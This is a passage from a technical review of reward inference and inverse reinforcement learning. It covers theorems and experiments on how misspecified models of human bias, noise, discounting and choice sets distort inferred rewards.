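The same limit of 0.5 applies if the learner is wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person on a slippery grid, where trying to step right takes her right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for moving exactly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages to 1. Both give each leftward move the negative of the matching rightward value, and purely vertical moves 0, so they predict identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where every step goes where the person intends, a robot would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

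This example requires the reward to depend on where the person lands rather than on the action itself. If the learner knows that the person cares only about which button she presses, this particular ambiguity disappears, but in most tasks people care about outcomes.

A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed policy. In any model where small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can almost reverse the inferred ranking. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a commuter who prefers A by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of mornings, and one who prefers B by the same amount takes A on 49.75%. A learner would need to observe roughly 150,000 mornings to estimate the percentage to within a quarter of a percentage point.

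Skalse and Abate say that this case is not too concerning by itself, since such tiny rewards are unlikely, but they also prove that requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help. A reward function could give 100 for either route and an extra 0.01 for A, which makes it large but leaves the commuter almost indifferent. In either version, a wrong choice loses her only 0.01 of reward. STARC treats the mistake as a complete reversal because it ignores scale, so this result is less worrying in practice than the one about discounting, where the mistake could matter a great deal to her.

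### How a tiny bias can cause a large error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a pessimistic theorem. They describe a reward function by one or more numerical parameters and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the log probability that the person's real policy gives to their actions and the log probability that the model gives to them. It is zero when the policy and the model agree.

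Their pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any model the learner might assume, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones that person is most likely to take.

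The proof constructs the person to fit a given dataset. It sets the true reward far from the one the learner will infer, then gives the person a strong attraction to very narrow ranges of actions around the recorded ones. In one example, actions run from 0 to 1, and a person whose parameter θ is close to 0 prefers actions near 0 but also greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the action 1. If the dataset contains only that action, the learner wrongly infers a θ close to 1.

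The bias barely affects the KL divergence because the interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. But the learner uses only the probability density at the recorded points, which are where the bias is. A fresh demonstration by the same person would almost certainly miss the interval, so Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. It illustrates the limits of inference from one dataset more than it describes how people behave.

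### When a small modelling error is safe

Their hopeful theorem averages over the datasets a person might produce, instead of choosing the person to suit one dataset:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence here is averaged over the states the person visits, given the true reward. The number c comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least c. Such a curve can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

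With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameter under which its model best predicts the person's behaviour. Because the curve bends by at least c, the true parameter predicts the behaviour worse than the chosen one by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. But the model with the true parameter falls short of perfect prediction by only the KL divergence, and no parameter can do better than perfect prediction. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most the KL divergence, which rearranges to the theorem.

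For example, suppose the learner watching the commuter choose between A and B knows that the difference in value lies between −3 and 3, and uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Then c is about 0.045, so 2/c is about 44. If the true difference is 1, the model predicts that she takes A on 73% of mornings. If a mild bias reduces her actual rate to 70%, the KL divergence is 0.0024, and the theorem guarantees that the inferred difference will be within 0.33 of the truth. The actual error is 0.15.

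If she takes A on only 10% of mornings because of the imaginary roadworks, the KL divergence is 0.89 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 39. This limit is uninformative, since the squared error in this range cannot exceed 36 anyway. The theorem gives a useful guarantee only for models that are already nearly right. It also weakens when people's choices are almost certain, because a change in reward then hardly affects what they do, which makes c small.

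Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The curve for "up" therefore has two peaks. A learner that sees the person go up could explain the move by either range, and a small error in its model could lead it to choose the wrong one. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the theorem when its assumption fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anybody noticing.

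### Grids, moon landings and ten people

Hong and colleagues simulated people with various biases on three 8-by-4 grids to see whether ordinary biases cause large errors. Each person could try to reach a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. A move went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knew everything about the reward except the value of the goal, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4.

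Some of the simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, so they headed for the distant goal even when the waypoint was safer. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The learner modelled both groups as unbiased and noisily optimal. Its error grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences led to small errors. Hong and colleagues calculated how often each person would visit each square instead of sampling trips, so these results have no sampling error.

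The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. The pattern was the same as before, both for simulated players who misjudged how strongly the thrusters would push the craft and for those who were still learning the game.

For the last test, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a single policy on all their games by behavioural cloning. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The test treated the cloned policy as the true human and gave the learner a series of models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the cloned policy. The more of the cloned policy the model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

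These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than the problem researchers normally face. Hong and colleagues already had the correct model, so they could move the learner's models straight towards it by mixing in more of it. Somebody improving a model of human behaviour has no such target, and may fix one error while introducing another. Pooling data from 10 players also hides any differences between them. In all of these tests, the learner had to infer only one number.

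### Why the theorems differ

Having only one unknown number in the reward function explains much of the disagreement, because it allows few of the strange combinations that cause problems in Skalse and Abate's theorems. For example, if the only unknown is the value of the goal, the learner cannot add a penalty for arriving somewhere and a bonus for leaving.

Strong log-concavity rules out such combinations. Adding a bonus at one step and cancelling it at the next leaves the learner's predictions unchanged, so the curve is flat in that direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues' reassuring theorem therefore cannot apply to a learner that considers every possible reward function, which is the case that Skalse and Abate's theorems on discounting and transitions mainly address.

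| | Skalse and Abate, 2023 | Skalse and Abate, 2024 | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of error in the reward | Same optimal policies, or same ranking of policies | STARC distance | Squared distance between parameters |
| Is there only one best-fitting reward? | No | No | Yes, by assumption |
| Cases covered | Every reward function in the set considered | Every reward function in the set considered | One constructed person (pessimistic theorem); average over datasets (hopeful theorem) |
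| Transfer to a new environment | No guarantee if transitions or discounting change | Distance applies to one environment at a time | No guarantee |

Skalse and Abate criticise three of these choices. Squared distance can be misleading, since multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes all its values without changing which behaviour is best, while a tiny reward function and its opposite are close together. The analysis also assumes a unique reward, although several reward functions usually fit the data equally well. Finally, it is unclear how often log-concavity holds in practice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limitations, and they assumed a unique reward to separate the effect of a wrong model from the ambiguity that exists even with a right one.

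Skalse and Abate point out that their own definition is demanding in a different way, because a single implausible reward function can stop a model from counting as robust even if the learner would do well for nearly all the others. If the true reward function is very likely to be in some smaller set, and the learner searches that set first, the model only needs to be robust within it.

The two groups' results on discounting differ partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a maximum size, and prove that the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the error in it. With rewards limited in this way, a tiny error can reverse only weak preferences, which hardly changes behaviour, but STARC counts those reversals in full. However, the constant in Hong and colleagues' formula is very large. For their grids, with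 five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, the formula allows a KL divergence of up to 500 if the person really discounts at 0.97. The squared error in the goal's value cannot exceed 9 anyway, so the simulations are much better evidence than the formula that mild impatience does little harm on these grids.

Neither group can guarantee that an inferred reward will work in a new setting. Hong and colleagues did not try to bound a robot's performance, because there are always environments that magnify a small difference between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model of the demonstrator guarantees the right optimal policies after a change in transitions or discounting, even if the model describes the person perfectly.

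Demonstrations in several environments can reduce ambiguity about the reward. Villin and colleagues prove that a learner that chooses informative environments can recover a reward that works across all of them, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version of their method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. An error remains in environments outside the set if they depend on parts of the reward that no demonstration revealed. The tests used simulated experts that followed the learner's model exactly, so they don't show how well the method would cope with human bias.

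### Better predictions can mean worse inferences

Hong and colleagues conclude that if their assumptions hold, improving the model of the person will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem does not quite prove this, because it only puts an upper limit on the error, and the error can rise while that limit falls.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a model's predictive accuracy, which is how well it predicts a person's actions given their goal, from its inferential accuracy, which is how well a learner using it identifies the goal from the actions. The paper shows that a model with higher predictive accuracy can have lower inferential accuracy. Milli and Dragan also tried to improve a learner using demonstrations from people, some of whom were trying to teach. Letting the learner estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

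This is possible because a model can predict well by accurately predicting details unrelated to the goal. Suppose a commuter always leaves at eight and chooses between a motorway and a back road. She prefers the motorway by 0.5, so under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 she takes it on 62% of mornings.

One learner assumes, wrongly, that she is equally likely to leave at half past seven or at eight, but it has the right model of how she chooses a road. Another knows that she always leaves at eight, but wrongly assumes that everybody has a habit of taking the motorway, which adds 1 to its apparent value. It therefore expects her to take the motorway on 82% of mornings. Given enough mornings and the right preference to start from, the two models compare as follows:

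| | Wrong about time, right about road | Right about time, wrong about road |
|---|---|---|
| Typical probability given to what she does each morning | 26% | 46% |
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Upper limit on squared error | 31 | 12 |
| Inferred preference for the motorway (true value 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Actual squared error | 0 | 1 |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, and the limits again assume that her preference lies between −3 and 3. The second model predicts her mornings much better, and its upper limit is less than half as high as the first model's. But it infers that she prefers the back road, because she takes the motorway less often than someone with the assumed habit would. The first model's mistake about departure times is harmless because the mistake is the same whatever she prefers. To infer a goal, a learner only needs to know how the probability of an action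 changes from one goal to another.

So a research team that replaced the first model with the second would see its predictions improve and could reasonably believe that it understood the commuter better. More data would only make the learner more certain that she likes the back road. The team could discover the mistake by testing the learner on people to whom it had assigned goals, or on simulated people whose goals it had programmed.

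## Tests with simulated demonstrators whose biases are known

Guesses about what a real person wants are hard to score because nobody has the right answer to compare them with. Researchers could ask people to describe their own reward functions, but *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that these reports may be biased too, and that researchers who misjudged the bias would never find out. Researchers also can't choose which biases a person has, and most people have several at once, including some that nobody has described yet.

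Simulation avoids both problems. The researcher writes a reward function, builds a simulated person whose planner has a known flaw, records what that person does, and checks how much probability the learner assigns to the true reward function.

### Changing one part of a planner

A perfect planner can work out how much each situation is worth by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update:

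new V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × old V(s′)]

For each action, the planner works out the action value Q from its current estimates, then keeps the highest. It can start by valuing everything at zero and repeat the update until the values stop changing. It then takes the best action in each state. Chan and colleagues created each kind of biased person by changing one part of the formula:

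| Part changed | Bias | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Random mistakes | A Boltzmann-weighted average replaces the maximum |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even likelier than they are |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem too likely, or bad ones do |
| Reward | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale | A logarithm shrinks large rewards, and losses get a different weight from gains |
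| Sum | Caring about the peak | The best single moment counts, not the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | γ is lower, planning stops after h steps, or discounting is hyperbolic (steep at first, then shallow) |

For example, the driver who paid a toll to reach a fast road had a γ of 0.9. If his γ were 0.6, the toll route would be worth −2 + 0.6 × 5 = 1 and the free route 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so he would take the free one. A learner that assumed 0.9 would then have to conclude that he dislikes tolls more than he does, or likes fast roads less than he does.

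The main experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of two random states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference, so any errors came from the demonstrator's behaviour or the learner's model of it, not from approximation.

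Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. A learner that assigns equal probability to each of 64 reward functions has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16.

### When the learner assumes random mistakes

Chan and colleagues compared a learner that had the correct model of each simulated demonstrator's bias with one that always used the Boltzmann model with β = 10. The Boltzmann learner did much worse. Whether the learner had the correct model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had. In some cases, the learner with the wrong model would have done better to ignore the demonstrator and keep its prior.

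Inference can give a worse score than keeping the prior because log loss penalises confident mistakes. The prior gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64, or 1.6%. If misleading behaviour leads the learner to lower this to 0.1%, its log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.9.

One of the paper's examples is set on a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice and two rewards, one near the top and one near the bottom. A simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for her to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes she considered both, so it infers that the top reward can't be much better, even though it may be worth far more to her.

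The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boltzmann model because it fixes β at 10. At β = 0 the model predicts the same random behaviour for every reward function, so the learner keeps its prior. A Boltzmann learner with the right β therefore can't do worse than the prior, although the right β may be 0, in which case it learns nothing. The learner would struggle to find the right β from behaviour alone, since a person who makes the same mistake every time looks very reliable.

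Log loss also measures the accuracy of the learner's beliefs rather than how well it would act. The result is compatible with the small errors Hong and colleagues found for slightly wrong models, since many of the biases Chan and colleagues simulated were large.

A rough model of the bias may be enough to improve on the Boltzmann model. Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and in many cases it still did much better than a learner that assumed random mistakes. They also tested learners that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. In one test, the person counted all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps and ignored later ones, while the learner assumed a low discount factor. In another, the person had a low discount factor and the learner assumed a fixed number of steps. The learner did better than the Boltzmann model in both tests,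 but the researchers still had to specify that the person was short-sighted.

### How a bias can reveal more

When the learner had the correct model of the demonstrator, it could infer the reward function better from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect planner. This held for at least one strength of every bias except the distorted reward, and the advantage grew with longer trajectories. At 30 steps, a strongly optimistic demonstrator was the most informative, followed by one with an "illusion of control" setting of 0.1 and then a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10. Despite the name, an illusion setting of 0.1 means that the demonstrator underestimates its control and treats each possible outcome as almost equally likely.

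These are the best settings for each bias, picked after seeing the results. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The experiment shows that some biases can help a learner that understands them, but not that a typical biased person is easier to learn from than a careful one.

In the frozen lake example, a demonstrator's bias can help a learner infer rewards. Suppose one reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 0 or 1. A perfect planner always takes the long way round a hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner can't infer the nearer reward's value from her route. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so a learner that knows about her short-sightedness can infer its value from her route.

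Chan and colleagues also tested this in a driving simulator. A car wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping up its speed. There were four possible reward functions, which differed only in how much the driver cared about speed. The learner knew exactly how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
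|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |
| No inference (prior) | 1.386 | 25% |

With seven steps of planning, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the reward function was, so the learner learned almost nothing. With three or five steps, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged. The log losses are almost exactly what one would expect from a learner that could tell only whether the driver had overtaken or merged. Such a learner's expected log loss is ln 2, or 0.693, if two of the four reward functions lead to overtaking, and ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824, if only one does.

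Another inference method, which looks for a single best-fitting reward, showed the same pattern. The similarity between the inferred and true weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was 0.999 at three steps, 0.940 at five and 0.350 at seven. Chan and colleagues made this test easier by starting the search at the true weights, which a real learner would not know, but at seven steps the search still drifted away from them.

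They explain these results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If θ is the reward function and d(θ) is the policy that the person's planner produces from it, then

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

H(θ) is the learner's uncertainty before it sees any behaviour, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains once it knows the whole policy. No uncertainty remains if every reward function leads to a different policy. If they all lead to the same policy, the mutual information is zero and no learner can do better than its prior. Maximising reward does not require a planner's policies to differ, and many reward functions share the same best policy.

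The proof for the Boltzmann model uses a single choice between two actions. One is worth 0 and the other is worth a positive whole number. A perfect planner always takes the second action, so the learner can't tell how much it is worth. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2, and 95% if it is worth 3, so the learner can infer its value from how often the person takes it.

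This proof assumes that the learner knows these percentages exactly, and learning them may take a lot of data. For example, if the action is worth 9, she takes the other one about once in 8,000 choices, and if it is worth 10, about once in 22,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reached a related conclusion about people who are still improving. Shrinking regret reveals only the person's preferred action in each state, whereas behaviour that approaches the Boltzmann model also limits the error in the rest of the inferred reward function, to a degree that depends on how often the person visits each state.

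The extra information matters mainly when a robot has to act somewhere new, because it can copy a perfect demonstrator if the task and place stay the same.

### Learning the planner from data

Nobody knows which biases a real person has, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The real cause is that people underestimate how long things take. A learner that assumed a bias towards immediate pleasure might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

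Behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward function from the way they plan, so the researchers needed two assumptions. They first assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still doesn't rule out a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses the worst action for getting it. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

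The learner represented the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the Bellman update. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network so that it learns how the demonstrator plans, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

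When some rewards were known, the learner trained its planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When none were known, it first trained the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators, plus a noisy version of each, navigating 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Of the six, one was optimal, one was myopic, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it and one was underconfident. The other two discounted hyperbolically, like a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 but takes the $100 when the day comes. The "naive" one didn't foresee this change in preference and gave in to small rewards along the way, while the "sophisticated" one took a longer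 and more dangerous route to avoid temptation.

The score was the reward a system would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have earned:

| How the learner modelled the person | Six noiseless people | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
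| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, near-optimal behaviour assumed | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the demonstrator's planner gave better results on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that errors in the network used as the learned planner cancelled the gain. When the simulated demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. The learner adjusts the rewards until the network behaves like the demonstrator, so any flaw in the network's planning causes errors in the inferred rewards.

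This conclusion holds for the noiseless demonstrators. The exact planner beat both learning methods for all six of them, even though it had the wrong model of five. A learner could score well on this test just by finding the best square, and most of the noiseless demonstrators eventually went there. For the noisy demonstrators, the exact planner scored about half as much as the learned ones, and it scored only 8.7% for the demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. The exact planner assumed almost perfect behaviour. The experiment didn't include one that allowed for realistic noise, so it is unclear how much the learned planners would have gained over such a planner.

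The assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal was essential. Without initial training on optimal behaviour, the learner with no known rewards scored between −4% and 3% on average. Yet when its planner and rewards were trained together from scratch, this learner was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version with initial training and 26% for the exact planner, which had inferred the demonstrator's rewards almost perfectly. Prediction is hard to score on these grids because equally good actions are common, but the result supports Milli and Dragan's warning that a model can predict behaviour better while inferring rewards less accurately.

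In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoided learning a planner by using supervised learning to train a network to infer the reward function directly from behaviour. They reran the grid benchmark with 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Their method scored close to the maximum for every kind of simulated demonstrator, and it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in every condition. They suspect this is because their method doesn't have to approximate the planner and then work backwards through it.

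Another test of the method used a simulated robot arm. In one task, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. The system inferred a reward function from these gestures that was good enough to move the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for a system trained on the true reward. Methods that assumed near-optimal demonstrations made no progress.

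The method worked better with demonstrations that were consistently wrong than with very noisy ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a learner that has seen enough examples can infer exactly where the goal is. Chan and colleagues described the same effect.

This approach needs a large set of examples in which the reward is already known. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut the training data for a reaching task from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100 each, performance fell from 0.93 to 0.50 of the distance to the goal. The people in the training data must also err in the same way as the people the system is later used with. Both conditions are easy to meet in simulation, but it is much harder to find thousands of tasks where we know what a real person wanted.

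### Mistaking which options a person had

A learner can also misjudge what a person wants, even if she chooses perfectly, when it is wrong about which options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices, although a larger, cheaper packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

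The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the available options. When the learner adds an option to this sum, it assumes that the person considered and rejected that option.

Freedman and colleagues tested this on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. The simulated person picked the best route from her own list, and the learner interpreted her choice using a different list. They measured regret as the reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list, so a negative number means that the mistake helped. There were 24 pairs of lists of each type:

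| Was the best route on the person's list? | Learner's list | Usual effect on the learner | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her routes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes she didn't have | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes she didn't have | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

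The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The first two rows have opposite numbers because, if the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping her list with the learner's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. Real learners may well err in one direction more often than the other, and then the gains and losses would not cancel.

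The last row contains the worst cases. Suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If every other route on the learner's list is shorter and has less lava, her choice looks like the worst one available. The learner infers that she likes lava and long journeys, when in fact she dislikes both. One such case had a regret of 24.7. A few cases like this account for most of the average regret, which has a standard error of about 1.3 with 24 pairs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that very large errors can happen than of the size of the average regret.

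Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of options, since the worst cases happen only when the list leaves out some of the person's options. But a long list misled the robot in the peanut example. It also misled the learner in their one experiment with a realistic bias, in which the person thought every route had to end at the goal. She walked through lava to get there, although she could have avoided it by stopping elsewhere. The learner assumed she had considered and rejected stopping elsewhere, and the regret was 0.666.

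### From planted biases to people

Most of these simulated people have a single flaw at a constant strength, sometimes with added noise. Real people have many flaws, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people's biases probably differ between tasks because they rely on rules of thumb suited to each. A bias may not affect all of a person's answers to the same kind of question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods because they adjust the assumed level of rationality for a whole situation, which also discounts the responses of people who avoided the bias.

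The researchers also chose the biases themselves, so they always had a correct model to give the learner. With real people, researchers must first infer the biases, and they can get them wrong. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) illustrates this with a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off at random. Psychologists had fitted a standard model to people's choices and found that people learned more from good news than from bad, and more from evidence that confirmed their choices. The paper fitted the same model to a simulated agent that used unbiased Bayesian inference, and found the same two biases. A Bayesian learner changes its beliefs less and less as evidence builds up, but the standard model assumes a constant rate of learning, so fitting it makes the slowdown look like bias. The people may still have been biased, but the fitted model could not show that they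 were. A learner that corrected for biases found in this way might therefore correct for errors that people had not made.

Simulated people with planted biases can help a robot notice when it may have misunderstood someone. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates people who attend to some features of a task and ignore others, by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient, either high or zero. It then measures how much each feature varies over samples of ten demonstrations, both when the simulated person cares about it and when she doesn't. The robot can compare a new person's demonstrations with these measurements. They are only a rough guide, because a real person might pay a little attention to a feature rather than all or none.

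Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate, so that robots can learn more from them. They say this would need studies with real people. It would also need some care, because the most informative simulated drivers were the ones who left the road.

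## Estimating how skilled a demonstrator is and learning to do better

Researchers rarely know which biases a person has, but may be able to estimate how reliable that person is. Several methods keep the Boltzmann model, or something close to it, and use the data to infer how good each demonstration is. Some are also designed to outperform the people they learn from.

### Fitting β to a person

Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann learner assumed that β was 10, however the person behaved. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each person. Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale, so the researchers first told the person which reward function to pursue. The learner then picked the β that made the person's choices most likely and used that value to infer reward functions it didn't know.

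The experiments used grids where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. Simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of trajectories, or chose when to stop a robot. The learner fitted β to five responses for each of four known reward functions, then inferred a new reward function from five more responses. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better policies than assuming β = 1, and these were almost as good as the policies learned with the true β.

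Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a learner that assumes a high β becomes very confident after a single choice, even when that choice is a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low estimate when β is uncertain.

Their theoretical argument for assuming a low β is weaker than the evidence from their simulations. They claim that if the person is perfect, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If the commuter prefers A by 0.1 and always takes it, a learner that assumes β = 1 can fit her choices better with a preference of 10 than with the true 0.1.

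A fitted β also helped with two systematic biases: short-sightedness and caring mainly about the most intense moments. Short-sightedness can make a person look noisier than she is. Suppose two roads cost the same now and lead, one step later, to rewards of 5 and 2. Their values differ by 2.7 with a discount factor of 0.9 and by 1.5 with a factor of 0.5. A person with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 then chooses like one with β ≈ 0.56 and a discount factor of 0.9. A lower β can only account for short-sightedness that leaves the order of the options unchanged. The driver who stopped paying the toll preferred the worse road, which no positive β can explain.

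Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic. The best β for an optimistic person varied across reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards worked poorly on new ones. Even for the other two biases, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one with a fitted β.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made demonstrating difficult. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

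The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons if the person was reliable and less informative if not, even when the person was equally reliable at both. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of trajectories, most of which give little information about the reward, but a learner asking for a comparison can choose an informative pair.

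Seven people is a small sample, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on getting a person to internalize a known reward function.

### When reliability varies

A driver may be careful at busy junctions and careless on quiet roads, and no single β describes both behaviours. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing β with a function β(s) that depends on the state. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to exp(Σ β(s) × R(s)), summed over the states it passes through.

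A learner cannot tell the two factors in that product apart by observing only one person. A driver who drifts between lanes on a quiet road may be careless there or may not mind which lane he is in. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share one reward function and differ in β(s). The learner also needs some limit on how β(s) can vary. Otherwise it could multiply the reward in one state by ten, divide everybody's β there by ten, and make the same predictions. Lerner makes both the reward and β depend on features of each state, which may or may not be restrictive enough.

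The paper describes experiments on grids and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but Lerner did not manage to run them. In its only result, which is preliminary, the method recovered the settings of simulated people who followed the model exactly.

### Separating accuracy from precision

A person can also pursue slightly the wrong thing very reliably. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called IRLEED that allows for this. It assumes that each demonstrator i acts on a personal version of a shared reward function:

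perceived reward = shared reward + εᵢ

A demonstrator with a small εᵢ is accurate. Each demonstrator also has a precision βᵢ, which sets how reliably they pursue the reward they perceive.

IRLEED starts with guesses for all of these quantities and predicts how each person will behave. It then compares features of the predicted and recorded trajectories, such as kilometres on motorways. It adjusts each person's εᵢ to reduce their mismatch, and adjusts the shared reward to reduce everyone's mismatches, giving more weight to people with a high βᵢ. If the predicted behaviour earns more of a person's perceived reward than the recorded behaviour did, IRLEED lowers that person's βᵢ. Weak demonstrations therefore have less influence on the shared reward, whereas robotics researchers sometimes discard them.

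Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL treats all demonstrations as if they came from one expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that it therefore performs only as well as the average demonstrator. IRLEED can do better, but it isn't guaranteed to find the true reward function. It could fit the data equally well by setting the shared reward to zero and attributing each person's preferences entirely to their own εᵢ. To discourage this, the version for complex tasks penalises large values of εᵢ.

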